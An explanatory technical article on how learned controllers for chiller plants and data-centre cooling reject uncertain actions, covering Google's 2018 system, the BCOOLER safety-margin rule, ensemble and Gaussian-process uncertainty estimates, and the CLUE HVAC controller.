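# Rejecting low-confidence actions in learned industrial control

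## What a learned plant controller does and where the confidence check sits

Industrial plants such as power stations, factories and the cooling systems of data centres run largely under automatic control. Over the past decade, some operators have handed part of that control to programs that use a model trained on the plant's own data. Such a program, called a learned controller, predicts what each of many possible actions would do to the plant and carries out the one with the best predicted result. Its predictions are better for some actions than for others, because the training data may include thousands of records of one way of running the pumps and none of another. Before any action reaches the equipment, a rule called a confidence filter removes those whose predicted effects are too uncertain.

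### Supervisory control

A chiller plant, the machinery that cools a large building with water, shows how the layers of control fit together. Cold water circulates through the building and picks up heat. A chiller, which works like a very large refrigerator, moves that heat into a second loop of water, and cooling towers release it to the outside air by evaporation. Sensors record temperatures, pressures, flow rates and power. Each chiller has its own local control loop, which adjusts the machine until the water leaving it reaches a target temperature, called the setpoint. The local loop can hold the water at 6°C or at 8°C, but it can't determine which setpoint uses less energy across the plant.

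Supervisory control, one level above the local loops, chooses their setpoints and switches machines on and off. In most chiller plants a rule-based program does this, as Luo, Paduraru and colleagues explain in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The paper reports live experiments that Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind and the building-controls company Trane ran at two commercial sites. Engineers write the program's rules from physics and past experience. Good rules are hard to write because the setpoints combine in a vast number of ways and the best combination changes with the weather, the heat load and the condition of the machines.

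A learned supervisory controller takes over choosing the plant's setpoints and on/off commands. Every few minutes it reads the sensors, lists candidate actions (each a full combination of setpoints and commands), predicts the outcome of each, and sends its choice to the local control loops. If it chooses the wrong water temperature, the local loops still work correctly and hold the water at that temperature.

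### Google's data-centre system of 2018

Google reached direct control of this kind in three steps. First, Gao (2014), in *Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization*, trained a neural network on operating data to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a building's total energy use to the energy its computing equipment uses. The mean error was 0.004, or about 0.4% at a PUE of 1.1. The second step was a system that recommended actions to human operators, which Evans and Gao (2016) described in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*. It used an ensemble, meaning several models trained for the same prediction, to forecast PUE. Two more ensembles forecast temperature and pressure over the next hour, to keep the recommended actions within operating limits. The operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out, and they told the developers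 that this took too much effort.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that acts directly, in a cycle that repeats every five minutes. A program in the cloud takes a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use, and the program picks the combination with the lowest predicted use that satisfies a set of safety constraints. It sends this choice to the data centre, where the local control system verifies and implements it. Operators still supervise but don't review each action beforehand, so software has to do some of the screening that people did under the recommendation system.

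Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. Two of them act before an action reaches the equipment:

- uncertainty estimation, so that the system implements only high-confidence actions;
- two-layer verification, in which the cloud program tests the chosen action against the operators' list of constraints and the local control system tests it again against its own.

Two more safeguards operate while the system runs: continuous monitoring for violations of the safety constraints, and constant communication between the cloud program and the plant. The remaining four concern how learned control ends. If the system violates a constraint, it automatically fails over to a neutral state. It makes the transfer smoothly to prevent sudden changes. Conventional rules and heuristics serve as a backup, and a human operator can override the learned controller at any time.

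The company reports that the improvement in cooling efficiency, measured in energy per ton of cooling against the plant's history, rose from 12% to around 30% over nine months. Gamble and Gao add that they deliberately confined the system to a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety, and planned to widen it later. The narrow range probably kept most candidate actions close to conditions that the training data already covered, which matters when judging the confidence filter. Evidence from other sites is thin. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that evidence from deployments of learned cooling has lagged behind the algorithms, and that performance has degraded in the field where conditions changed.

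### What Google published about confidence

Gamble and Gao write that the program calculates its confidence that each of "billions" of potential actions is a good one, and eliminates those with low confidence. They give no formula for the confidence, no threshold below which an action is eliminated, and no figure for how many actions this filter removes. They also don't define "good". It could mean that the action will save energy or that it will keep the servers cool enough, and a model can have ample data on one and very little on the other.

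*Optimizing Data Center Controls Using Neural Networks* (Evans, Gao and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind patent filed in January 2017, describes a program that divides each adjustable setting into steps and lists every possible combination. A valve that opens from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 has 21 positions. Seven settings with 21 positions each make about 1.8 billion combinations, so "billions" may be the size of such a grid, where neighbouring combinations hardly differ. Separate constraint models then predict quantities such as water temperature and pressure over the next hour, and the program discards the combinations that would break a limit. For the rest, an ensemble of perhaps ten models, each trained on its own random resample of the plant's history, predicts the PUE.

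The program described in the patent penalizes actions on which the ensemble's models disagree, but does not eliminate them. In one version, it takes the mean of the predicted PUE values and adds a constant multiple of their standard deviation, which measures how far the predictions spread. A lower PUE is better, so the addition moves an uncertain action down the ranking. A patent describes possible implementations, and Google may have run something stricter in 2018, or the announcement may have been loosely worded. The published material does not show which explanation is right.

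It is also unclear whether Google's data-centre controller used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards that follow its actions, or only predictive control, which forecasts the results of actions and picks the best forecast. The 2018 announcement never mentions reinforcement learning, and its description would fit either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) accepts the commercial-building experiments of Luo and colleagues as a field case of reinforcement learning, but does not count Google's data centres as a confirmed case unless a public primary source shows that the controller used it.

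Luo and colleagues, however, call their commercial cooling method a reinforcement learning algorithm and state that its core is similar to the one in Google's data centres. This statement comes from the companies that built both systems, so it is close to the source that Rawat asks for, although "similar" is imprecise and the 2022 paper does not separately specify the earlier controller. The patent of Evans and colleagues also mentions a reinforcement learning loop, again as a possible implementation. The label matters little for the confidence filter, because both kinds of controller can rank candidate actions by a model's predictions, and those predictions can be poor for actions that the plant has seldom tried.

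### Two kinds of uncertainty

Predictions about a plant can be wrong for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and more data could reduce it. For example, in the buildings that Luo and colleagues studied, the rule-based controller was deterministic, so the historical records repeated many of the same actions, and a model trained on them had little basis for predicting what any other action would do. Running the plant a few times at an untried setpoint would supply some of the missing information.

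Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the plant or its surroundings, and more data does not remove it. For example, cooling demand in a commercial building changes with the number of people inside. A model may have years of records for a certain setpoint and still be unable to predict whether a crowd will enter a shopping centre in the next half hour. Data centres have less of this uncertainty because their cooling demand tends to be fairly stable. The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends partly on what the instruments measure. If the building's owner installed people counters at the doors, a model could learn some of what had seemed random.

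A filter can make poor decisions if it treats unpredictable conditions and a lack of data as the same kind of uncertainty. It may reject a well-tried setpoint because conditions that afternoon are hard to predict, even though the same conditions would affect every alternative. And if it rejects every untried setpoint, the plant never produces the data that would make those setpoints less uncertain.

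### Four uses of an uncertainty estimate

A controller that has an estimate of its uncertainty can refuse an action, widen a safety margin, lower the action's score, or give up control of the whole plant. Writers sometimes call all four of these "rejecting low-confidence actions", but they lead to different choices. In an example with invented figures, a plant must keep its water at or below 8.0°C for the next hour, and the controller has three candidate actions, which differ in the number of chillers running and the speed of the pumps. The number after each ± is one standard deviation.

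| Candidate | Predicted peak water temperature | Predicted power |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7.4 ± 0.2°C | 500 ± 10 kW |
| B | 7.2 ± 0.9°C | 470 ± 15 kW |
| C | 5.5 ± 0.9°C | 480 ± 40 kW |

A controller that ignores uncertainty picks B, which uses the least power and has a predicted temperature under the limit.

**Refusing an action outright** means setting a ceiling on the uncertainty itself. With a ceiling of 0.5°C, the controller rejects B and C and picks A. It rejects C even though C's predicted temperature is low enough that an error of two standard deviations would still leave the water under 8.0°C. This use is the closest to Gamble and Gao's wording.

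**Widening a safety margin** means comparing the limit with the prediction plus some multiple of its uncertainty. With a multiple of one, A comes to 7.6°C, B to 8.1°C and C to 6.4°C. Only B fails, and the controller picks C. An uncertain action can still pass if its prediction is far enough below the limit.

**Lowering an action's score** means adding the uncertainty to its predicted power use, as in the patent of Evans and colleagues. The power figures become 510, 485 and 520 kW, and the controller goes back to B. The penalty accounts for uncertainty in the energy forecast but not in the water temperature, which has a fair chance of exceeding the limit. The commercial cooling algorithm of Luo and colleagues uses both a margin on the limits and a penalty on the score, which together would pick A here. The Evans patent also describes an exploratory mode that reverses the sign of the penalty,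 so uncertain actions rank higher.

**Handing the whole plant to a fallback controller**, usually the conventional rule-based program, rejects the learned controller as a whole rather than one candidate action. *Integrating Machine Learning into Control Systems for Industrial Facilities* (Gao, Gamble and colleagues, 2022), a Google patent application whose inventors include both writers of the 2018 announcement, describes a local controller that can make this switch when the proposed settings become unstable. One of its tests uses the variance of recently proposed values for a setting. This measures how much the proposals change over time, not how much the models in an ensemble disagree about a single action, so a model that keeps proposing the same poor setpoint passes.

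### Why a limit check is not a confidence check

Plants had limits on their settings long before they had learned controllers. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a facility may run at most ten cooling towers at once. If ten are already on and the learned controller proposes starting another, the local controller checks the proposal against the limit and rejects it, without using any prediction.

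Suppose the learned controller proposes running ten towers on a freezing night, when the plant has never run more than four in such weather. The limit check lets the proposal through because ten towers are allowed. A confidence filter that works properly would stop it because the model has no records to predict the effect from. The limit check can also block an action that the filter would accept. For example, the operators may have years of data on running eleven towers and still forbid it, perhaps to keep one in reserve.

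Luo and colleagues make a related distinction between constraints on actions and constraints on later sensor readings. A controller can guarantee that it meets the first kind by never generating a candidate outside the permitted range. Meeting the second kind, such as keeping the water below a certain temperature over the next hour, depends on how the plant responds, so any guarantee is only as reliable as the model's predictions. An uncertainty estimate is useful for this second kind of constraint.

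The confidence check sits beside the model, upstream of the plant's own safeguards, because those safeguards do not measure how much data supported the model's prediction. The local controller that Gao and colleagues describe receives the proposed settings and, optionally, a heartbeat, a regular signal confirming that the link to the learned controller is working. It can compare each setting with its permitted range, look for sudden jumps, and refuse to proceed if a sensor already reads too high. If the confidence check wrongly passes a steady, permitted setting whose effect is poorly known, and the sensors read normally at that moment, the local controller will apply it.

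## How candidate actions are scored and discarded in a commercial cooling plant

Google's 2018 announcement gave no formula for its confidence filter. Luo and colleagues print one, along with its settings, for the commercial cooling controller that DeepMind, Google and Trane tested. They call the controller BCOOLER, and theirs is the fullest public account of such a filter in a working plant. Every five minutes the program goes through four steps:

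1. It generates about 100,000 candidate actions that the plant's operating rules allow.
2. Ten neural networks predict, for each candidate, the plant's energy use and 24 other quantities that have to stay within limits.
3. The program discards each candidate for which any of the 24 predictions, plus a margin for uncertainty, goes past its limit.
4. From the remaining candidates it usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty.

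It has to finish within about a minute, while the sensor readings are still fresh.

### Generating the candidates

A BCOOLER action is a list of twelve settings. Seven vary continuously, such as each chiller's temperature setpoint (40 to 52°F) and the flow of condenser water, which carries heat from the chillers to the cooling towers (700 to 5,400 gallons per minute). The other five are counts, such as the number of cooling towers running. Even a coarse grid, with four values for each continuous setting, contains about 7 million combinations.

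The program reduces this number without making any predictions. First, it applies 59 constraints on the actions, which the developers drew up with Trane and the facility managers. It checks each setting separately and drops forbidden values before combining settings. Second, for each continuous setting, it samples many values close to the present one and a few further away, which allows fine adjustments and an occasional large move. If more than 100,000 combinations are left, the program keeps a random sample of about that size.

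Many reinforcement learning controllers use a policy network, which takes in sensor readings and outputs a single action, so there is no list of candidates to filter. Luo and colleagues decided against this design partly because training one network to respect all the constraints would have required careful tuning of the trade-offs between them. A program that searches a list can enforce each constraint separately by deleting the candidates that violate it.

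During the trials, hand-written rules rather than the learned model determined how many chillers to run, because the effects of starting or stopping a chiller last much longer than the model's 15-minute horizon.

### Predicting energy use and 24 constrained quantities

Each network takes 50 sensor readings and the 12 settings of the candidate action as input, and makes 25 predictions. One is the chiller plant's average power over the next 15 minutes. Each of the other 24 is the highest value a particular sensor will reach in that time, or the lowest if the limit is a minimum. The networks predict extremes rather than averages for these sensors because water that averages 44°F can still peak above a limit of 45°F. For 100,000 candidates, ten networks make 25 million predictions at each decision.

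The networks learn from the plant's own records to predict what the sensors will show over the next 15 minutes. Their predictions for a candidate action are therefore based on the plant being run afterwards as it was in the records. Researchers call this approach behaviour value estimation (BVE). BCOOLER retrains the networks every day, but a month of operation supplies only about 10,000 examples.

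All ten networks have the same structure and train on the same records, but they start from different random numbers and receive the data in different orders. The program uses the mean of their predictions as its forecast and the standard deviation as its uncertainty. Training tends to pull the networks towards the same answer when the records contain many similar cases. When there are few, the predictions spread out because the networks' different starting points still affect them.

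The spread of the ten networks' predictions reflects mostly epistemic uncertainty, because training minimizes squared error, which pushes each network towards the average outcome. Suppose a crowd enters the shopping centre on half of all similar afternoons. All ten networks may then predict a water temperature midway between the two outcomes, and their standard deviation will be small even though the actual temperature is hard to predict. BCOOLER has no separate term for this kind of randomness.

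### The safety margin rule

BCOOLER's filter is a safety margin rule: it accepts an action only if the predicted value plus a multiple of its uncertainty stays within the limit. With μ for the mean of the ten predictions, σ for their standard deviation and u for an upper limit, the program keeps a candidate if

μ + ασ ≤ u.

The constant α sets the size of the margin, and BCOOLER uses α = 1. For a lower limit, the margin works in the opposite direction. A candidate has to pass the check for all 24 quantities, so a single doubtful prediction is enough to remove it.

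Rearranging the formula gives σ ≤ (u − μ)/α. With α at 1, the uncertainty can be no greater than the distance from the prediction up to the limit. A predicted temperature four degrees below the limit can be uncertain by up to four degrees, while one half a degree below can be uncertain by only half a degree. If the prediction is past the limit, the candidate fails no matter how closely the networks' predictions agree.

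In their data-centre patent, Evans and colleagues mention no such margin at the step that removes candidates likely to break a limit. Google's 2018 controller may already have had the margin, since Luo and colleagues say the core of its algorithm is similar to theirs, but they don't say when the margin was added.

The developers could instead have added a penalty to the energy score for each predicted breach of a limit. In principle this would have suited the plants, whose managers could accept a small amount of violation. But setting the penalty requires deciding how many kilowatts a degree of excess water temperature is worth, and Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get such values. They also couldn't strictly guarantee that the plant would stay within its limits, so they used a rule that keeps it there if the predictions are correct, and adjusted the rule by hand where necessary.

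Rawat describes a similar problem with penalties in a DeepMind controller for video compression, which had to keep each video under a target data rate. Its developers found that no single penalty weight suited every video and target, so they scored each attempt against the controller's earlier results on the same video. This method would be hard to use in a cooling plant, because operators can't repeat an afternoon under the same conditions.

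### Choosing among the remaining candidates

In normal operation, the program adds α times the standard deviation of each candidate's energy prediction to the mean and picks the candidate with the lowest total. Unlike the safety margin, this penalty is meant to keep the controller close to actions like those in its training data, where its energy predictions are more reliable. An error in the energy prediction wastes electricity, whereas an error in predicting a constrained quantity can leave a building too warm or push equipment outside its operating range. That may be why BCOOLER ranks an action lower for uncertainty about energy but discards it for uncertainty about a constrained quantity.

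The published algorithm uses the same α for both purposes, so the two can't be adjusted independently. An operator who raised α to widen the temperature margin would also make the controller less likely to try actions with uncertain energy use.

The chosen action then goes to the building management system, which runs its own safety checks and can modify the action before passing it to the equipment. If the filter leaves no candidates, the rule-based controller takes over.

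### Why exploration reverses the sign

BCOOLER explores at a random 5% of time steps. At these steps, it subtracts the energy uncertainty from the predicted power instead of adding it as usual, which ranks uncertain candidates higher. It then draws one of the remaining candidates at random, favoring those ranked higher. With a decision every five minutes, this comes to about 14 exploratory actions per full day of control.

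The sign changes because the program now has to gather information as well as keep energy use low. A constant penalty would keep it away from poorly known settings, even though trying one can reveal a way to run the plant on less energy. If the setting turns out to use a lot of energy, the new data should bring the networks' predictions closer together, and the setting loses its bonus.

BCOOLER needed data from its own operation because the rule-based controller's repetitive logs contained little evidence about alternative actions. The team improved the model by training it only on this data, even though the rule-based controller had produced roughly ten times as much.

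The method comes from research on bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. A standard solution is to calculate a plausible upper bound on each machine's average payout and play the machine with the highest bound. Chen, Sidor and colleagues applied this idea to video games in *UCB Exploration via Q-Ensembles* (2017). Their program made ten estimates of the long-term score after each move, then chose the move whose estimates had the highest mean plus a small multiple of their standard deviation. Of the four methods they compared, it did best in 30 of 49 Atari games.

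The program of Chen and colleagues could add the bonus at every step because a bad move in an Atari game only loses points. In a cooling plant a bad move affects people and machines, so BCOOLER restricts exploration. It explores on one step in twenty, and it applies the safety margin rule before deciding whether to explore. Exploring reverses the sign only in the energy term, so the safety margin is still added. The program therefore rejects an action in both modes if its predicted water temperature is uncertain and close to the limit, even if the action might save energy.

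This protection can delay energy savings. Chillers generally use less power when they supply warmer water, so some of the lowest-power actions lie just under the temperature limit. The plant can't test an uncertain action there until data from safer, similar settings has narrowed the temperature prediction.

The exploration bonus can also be too small for an untried action if the networks happen to make similar predictions about it. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trains each of several networks to match a fixed random function and uses the largest error as the bonus. The program can calculate the random function for any action, so it can measure these errors directly rather than rely on disagreement between networks. The paper also works out how many networks and how large a bonus are enough to make the initial estimates optimistic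 with high probability.

### An example with four actions

In the following example, a plant has to keep its supply water at or below 45°F, a limit Luo and colleagues also use in their examples, and α is 1. The predictions for the four candidates are invented, and the number after each ± is one standard deviation. Water temperature is the only constrained quantity, to keep the example short.

| Candidate | Predicted peak water temperature | Temperature plus margin | Result | Predicted power | Power plus penalty | Power minus bonus |
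|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.2 ± 0.3°F | 44.5°F | kept | 410 ± 10 kW | 420 kW | 400 kW |
| B | 43.0 ± 2.5°F | 45.5°F | discarded | 380 ± 15 kW | – | – |
| C | 41.0 ± 2.5°F | 43.5°F | kept | 430 ± 40 kW | 470 kW | 390 kW |
| D | 45.2 ± 0.1°F | 45.3°F | discarded | not needed | – | – |

The filter removes B and D. In normal operation the program chooses A, which scores 420 kW against 470 kW for C. When it explores, C scores better, at 390 kW against 400 kW for A.

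When the program explores, it chooses at random, so C is only more likely to be chosen than A. Each candidate's weight is exp(β × score), where the score is the negative of the figure in the last column and β is a constant that BCOOLER sets to 0.01. If power is in kilowatts, C's 10 kW advantage makes its weight about 1.1 times A's, so the probabilities are about 52% for C and 48% for A.

If scores are in kilowatts, a β this small gives a candidate that scores 100 kW worse than the best more than a third of the best one's weight, so exploration would be close to a random draw from everything that passed the filter. The paper doesn't state the unit, however, and with scores in watts the same β would make the program pick the best-scoring candidate almost every time.

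B and C both have an uncertainty of 2.5°F, but only C's prediction is far enough below the limit to pass. A cut-off based on uncertainty alone, set at 2°F for instance, would remove both. It would keep D, which has the smallest uncertainty of the four, so the plant would need a separate check to catch D's predicted breach of the limit. Both methods choose A in normal operation, but during exploration a plant with the uncertainty cut-off could never try C and learn how much power it actually uses.

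"Rejecting low-confidence actions" only partly describes this filter. Of the two rejected actions, only B fails for lack of confidence. The program discards D because the networks all predict that it will make the water too warm.

The margin increases energy use in this example. Without it, B would pass because its predicted temperature is below 45°F, and it would be selected because it uses the least power. A uses 30 kW more, or about 8%, and that extra energy is wasted if B's water would have stayed at 43°F. B would also pass with any α below 0.8. An α of 2 would remove C and leave only A, and an α of 3 would remove all four candidates.

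Keeping C makes sense only if its predicted temperature is roughly right. If the plant has never run anything like C, the 41.0°F is an extrapolation and could be wrong by far more than 2.5°F. The pure cut-off is more cautious here because it rejects C however low the predicted temperature is. It still relies on the networks disagreeing about unfamiliar actions, so it would not help if they were all wrong in the same way. A designer could combine the two methods by adding a ceiling on σ to the safety margin rule, though BCOOLER's published algorithm has no such ceiling.

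### Results at two sites

Luo and colleagues tested BCOOLER on a chiller plant that cools several buildings on a university campus, and in a mixed-use building with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. In each three-month trial, BCOOLER and Trane's rule-based controller ran on alternate days. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Rawat assigns the 9% to the campus and the 13% to the mixed-use building, based on the order in which the paper introduces the sites.

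Trane's controller was a fairly strong baseline, because engineers had tuned it while preparing the buildings for the trials. Luo and colleagues expect savings to be higher against an average plant. However, the season may have increased BCOOLER's savings. Both trials took place in the months between warm and cool weather, and BCOOLER saved more when it was cooler outside and the building needed less cooling. In hot weather with a heavy load, it still outperformed the rule-based controller, but by less. One possible explanation in the paper is that the machines then run close to full capacity, which leaves few choices to improve on. A site with a long, hot summer might therefore save less over a whole year than these trials suggest.

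Some of the savings came from a trade-off between the cooling towers and the chillers. The rule-based controller kept the condenser water at a fixed setpoint, while BCOOLER often chose a lower one. The towers then used more power, but the chillers ran more efficiently and the plant's total power use fell. BCOOLER also took advantage of differences between sensor readings. When a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, BCOOLER could set the chiller to 47°F and still meet the main pipe's 45°F limit. A fixed 45°F ceiling on the chiller's setpoint would have prevented this.

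The savings at one site also grew as the trial went on. More training data and software fixes may have improved the model, while the autumn weather left more room for savings. All three changed during the same months, so the trial can't separate their effects.

Using data from one of the two trials, Luo and colleagues report that BCOOLER met the 24 limits most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller. Both controllers broke some limits that turned out to be too tight, and the team worked with Trane to correct those limits. Doing about as well as the existing controller is a sensible standard for a building manager, but it is weaker evidence about the safety margin rule, because the hand-written chiller rules and the building management system's checks also helped keep the plant within its limits.

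To measure the rule's effect, the team would have had to run BCOOLER with and without the margin for long enough that both versions faced similar weather and cooling demand. Luo and colleagues report no such comparisons for any part of the system, because three months was too short. The trials therefore don't show how many breaches the margin prevented or how much extra energy the plant used because of it.

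## Ways to estimate confidence in an action

BCOOLER measures uncertainty by the spread of ten networks' predictions. A controller can also estimate uncertainty from a single model, or from the distance between a candidate action and the plant's past records. The choice of method affects how long each decision takes and how much plant data the controller needs. It also affects how to interpret a large value, which may reflect missing data or a plant that behaves erratically however much data there is.

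### The situation and the action

A plant can be in a familiar state and still have no records of the action under consideration. Suppose a chiller plant has logged 300 mild afternoons at half load, always with two chillers running. A confidence score based only on sensor readings would be high for running three chillers on such an afternoon, even though none of the 300 similar cases includes that action.

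Theorists handle this by counting pairs of states and actions. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) covers problems with a limited number of states and actions, where the uncertainty of taking action a in state s depends on

Var(s, a) / n(s, a).

Var(s, a) is the variance of what follows the action, which is the aleatoric part. n(s, a) is the number of records with that state and action, and 1/n is the epistemic part. In the chiller example, n is 300 for two chillers and zero for three, so the records provide no estimate for three.

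A cooling plant's readings vary continuously, so hardly any two records match exactly and counting matching records doesn't work. The methods below replace the count with a measure of similarity or disagreement, and they can take the candidate action as an input along with the readings. However, a distance that gives equal weight to BCOOLER's 50 readings and 12 settings may be small because the readings match, even though one setting is far from anything in the records.

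In a record heatwave, every action is uncertain because the state itself is unfamiliar. The controller can detect this by comparing the uncertainty of candidate actions. If even the least uncertain one is highly uncertain, switching actions won't help much, which is a reason for the controller to give up control of the plant.

### Ensembles

To get an ensemble's estimate, the controller feeds the same input x, made up of the sensor readings and one candidate action, to each of M trained models. It then calculates the mean and variance of their predictions μ₁(x) to μ_M(x):

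μ(x) = (1/M) Σ μₘ(x)

σ²(x) = (1/M) Σ μₘ(x)² − μ(x)²

Estimating confidence from the agreement between models works only if the models differ. Ten identical copies would make the same prediction for every action, even when that prediction was wrong. BCOOLER's networks differ in their starting weights and data order, and the models in the patent by Evans and colleagues differ in the records they are trained on.

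With few models, σ is only a rough estimate. If the predictions follow a bell curve, a σ from five models is typically off by about a third, and one from ten models by about a quarter. With two models, σ is half the gap between their predictions, so it can be close to zero when they agree by chance. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses two, because many algorithms that learn from fixed records already keep two networks, so the estimate takes almost no extra computation.

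Larger ensembles slow training. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, found that training with four separate networks ran at 64% of the speed of training with one, and training with 64 ran at 11%. Designs that share most of their weights between members were much faster, but they failed on the hardest tasks with most of the settings the team tried. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shared-weight ensemble that needs about as much computation as a single network, but that alone doesn't resolve the reliability problem.

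The spread may also not measure uncertainty in the usual statistical sense. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) analyses ensembles whose models have more adjustable parameters than there are data points, as many neural networks do. Their variance measures how far one member tends to be from a single, much larger model, and it matches the uncertainty of formal statistics only under strong assumptions about independence. An engineer can still use σ to rank actions, but shouldn't read it as a probability of error without checking it against the plant's records.

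### Ensembles that share a training target

A further problem arises when an ensemble predicts long-term value, the total reward that follows an action far into the future. No single record contains that total, so a value network usually learns from a target that adds the reward over the next step to the network's own estimate of the value from then on. To make the controller cautious, a designer can train each network on its own targets and subtract the ensemble's standard deviation afterwards. A common alternative is to subtract it during training, by calculating one cautious target that all the networks share.

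Ghasemipour and colleagues showed that a shared target can make the controller less cautious. In their analysis of very wide networks, a matrix B carries the uncertainty at later steps back to earlier ones, and some of its entries can be negative. With δ for the networks' random deviations and E for the average over the ensemble, the two methods subtract these amounts:

- independent targets: √E[(Bδ)²]
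- shared targets: B√E[δ²]

The penalty from independent targets is the root of an average of squares, so it can't be negative. The penalty from shared targets can be, and subtracting a negative penalty raises the uncertain action's value. Suppose one row of B is (1, −1) and the two deviations are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.5. Shared targets subtract 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, which raises the action's value by 0.3. Independent targets subtract √(0.04 + 0.25), or about 0.54.

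The team generated 1,000 random problems, left out those in which training could diverge, and found the unwanted bonus in 221. It then compared the methods on standard benchmarks. On simulated running robots, four networks with this kind of shared target did worse than one network. In maze tasks, the program had to use records of aimless runs to find a route to the far corner. Shared targets failed completely on these tasks. On the two sets of records from the largest maze, 64 independently trained networks scored 73 and 71, while the best earlier method scored 40 and 48.

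Researchers still use shared targets. *A Tutorial* (2025) presents a pair of networks trained on a common target, the lower of their two predictions, as a practical way to add caution. Ghasemipour and colleagues had found that this version did as well as independent targets on the robot tasks with four networks, but that its performance dropped on 7 of 12 datasets with 64 networks. *UNIQ* (2026) also subtracts a multiple of an ensemble's disagreement in the training target, and may have the same flaw, depending on how the ensemble's members are trained. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) finds that methods for estimating value uncertainty, which typically use ensembles, are still brittle across environments.

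BCOOLER avoids the problem by training its networks on outcomes measured over a fixed look-ahead period, so no network's prediction enters a training target. Luo and colleagues chose measured targets partly because maximum and minimum readings are hard to learn with the step-by-step method. The problem matters more for a plant whose controller has to plan hours ahead.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process predicts the result of an action from the most similar past records, and its uncertainty grows as the similarity falls. A formula called the kernel defines similarity. A common choice is

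k(x, x′) = θ exp(−½ (x − x′)ᵀ Θ⁻² (x − x′)),

which equals θ when two inputs are identical and falls towards zero as they move apart. The matrix Θ determines how quickly similarity falls along each input, so a degree of room temperature can count for more than a degree outdoors.

Let X stand for the inputs in the plant's records, K for the table of similarities between every pair of records, I for the identity matrix and σₙ² for the variance of random noise. The variance of the prediction at x is

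σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X)(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹k(X, x).

The first term is the uncertainty before any data, and the second is how much the records reduce it. With a single noise-free record and θ = 1, the formula reduces to 1 − k². A candidate with a similarity of 0.9 to that record has a σ of 0.44, while one with a similarity of 0.1 has a σ of 0.99, so the record barely reduces the uncertainty about the second candidate.

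This formula doesn't use the measured outcomes. If two nearly identical records had very different results, σ would stay the same unless someone refitted the kernel or the noise level. A Gaussian process's σ therefore measures distance from the data, scaled by the kernel, and a poor kernel can give an untried setpoint a low σ.

The calculation also becomes slow as records accumulate. Inverting the table for n records takes work that grows with n³, so ten times the data means roughly a thousand times the work. Each variance then takes about n² multiplications. For BCOOLER's 100,000 candidates and a month of 10,000 records, that is about 10 trillion multiplications per predicted quantity. Approximations that replace the records with a smaller set of points can reduce the work.

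### CLUE, a building controller with a Gaussian process

Ding, An and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe and Data-efficient Model-based Reinforcement Learning System for HVAC Control*, built a confidence filter around a Gaussian process. Their controller, CLUE, chooses the heating and cooling setpoints in a simulated five-zone office of 463 square metres. The kernel compares eight inputs: the weather, the number of occupants, the zone temperature and the two setpoints. Every 15 minutes, the program follows this procedure:

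1. It generates 1,000 plans, each a sequence of setpoints for the next 20 time steps.
2. The Gaussian process predicts the zone temperature after each plan's first action, with a standard deviation σ.
3. The program discards every plan whose first σ is above a threshold ε.
4. It predicts the rest of each remaining plan and scores it by adding up, over the steps, the reward for comfort and low energy use minus 0.01σ. Later steps count for less.
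5. It carries out the first action of the best plan, or hands that step to the building's rule-based controller if no plan is left.

The filter checks only the first action because the program replans before any later action takes effect. Uncertainty later in a plan lowers its score but can't remove the plan. The paper also describes a version of the last step that averages the remaining plans, weighted by score. This could weaken the filter, since the average of two well-tried setpoints may be one the building has never used.

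#### Finding the threshold

A building manager is more likely to have a view about degrees of error than about the σ of a Gaussian process. CLUE therefore lets the manager specify the largest acceptable prediction error, e\*, and searches past records for a matching ε. For each record i, the program compares the prediction μᵢ with the measured temperature yᵢ. It chooses the ε that minimizes

count(|yᵢ − μᵢ| < e\*) − count(|yᵢ − μᵢ| > e\*), over the records with σᵢ > ε.

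Minimizing the number of false alarms minus the number of correct alarms gives the highest overall share of correct classifications. The same e\* of 0.5°C led to an ε of 0.3 in Pittsburgh, 0.5 in New York and 1.0 in Tucson, so a threshold from one building can't simply be copied to another.

This search has two weaknesses. It treats a missed error as no worse than a needless refusal, which seems wrong for a safety check. It also uses the seven days of data that the team used to tune the model. A Gaussian process tends to have small errors and small variances on its training data, so the chosen threshold may not work well in new conditions.

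The team also tested how well the flags identified errors above 1°C over the following 30 days. In the Tucson July test, the model flagged 99.9% of the large errors, but only 3.6% of its flags were correct. Its flagging was 94.7% accurate overall. These figures imply that about 0.2% of predictions had large errors, so a check that never flagged anything would have been about 99.8% accurate. In Pittsburgh in January, the model missed about a third of the large errors. An ensemble of five networks missed 84% of its own large errors in Pittsburgh in July, and its results changed noticeably when the team retrained it.

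#### Results

Ding and colleagues ran CLUE in simulated January and July weather for Pittsburgh, Tucson and New York. Comfort violations, meaning time steps with the temperature outside the comfort range, were 12.07% lower on average than with earlier controllers of the same general type, and energy use was similar. In a separate test of data needs, CLUE's performance levelled off after seven days of data, while an ensemble-based controller took 50 days to beat the building's default controller and another 250 to reach its best performance.

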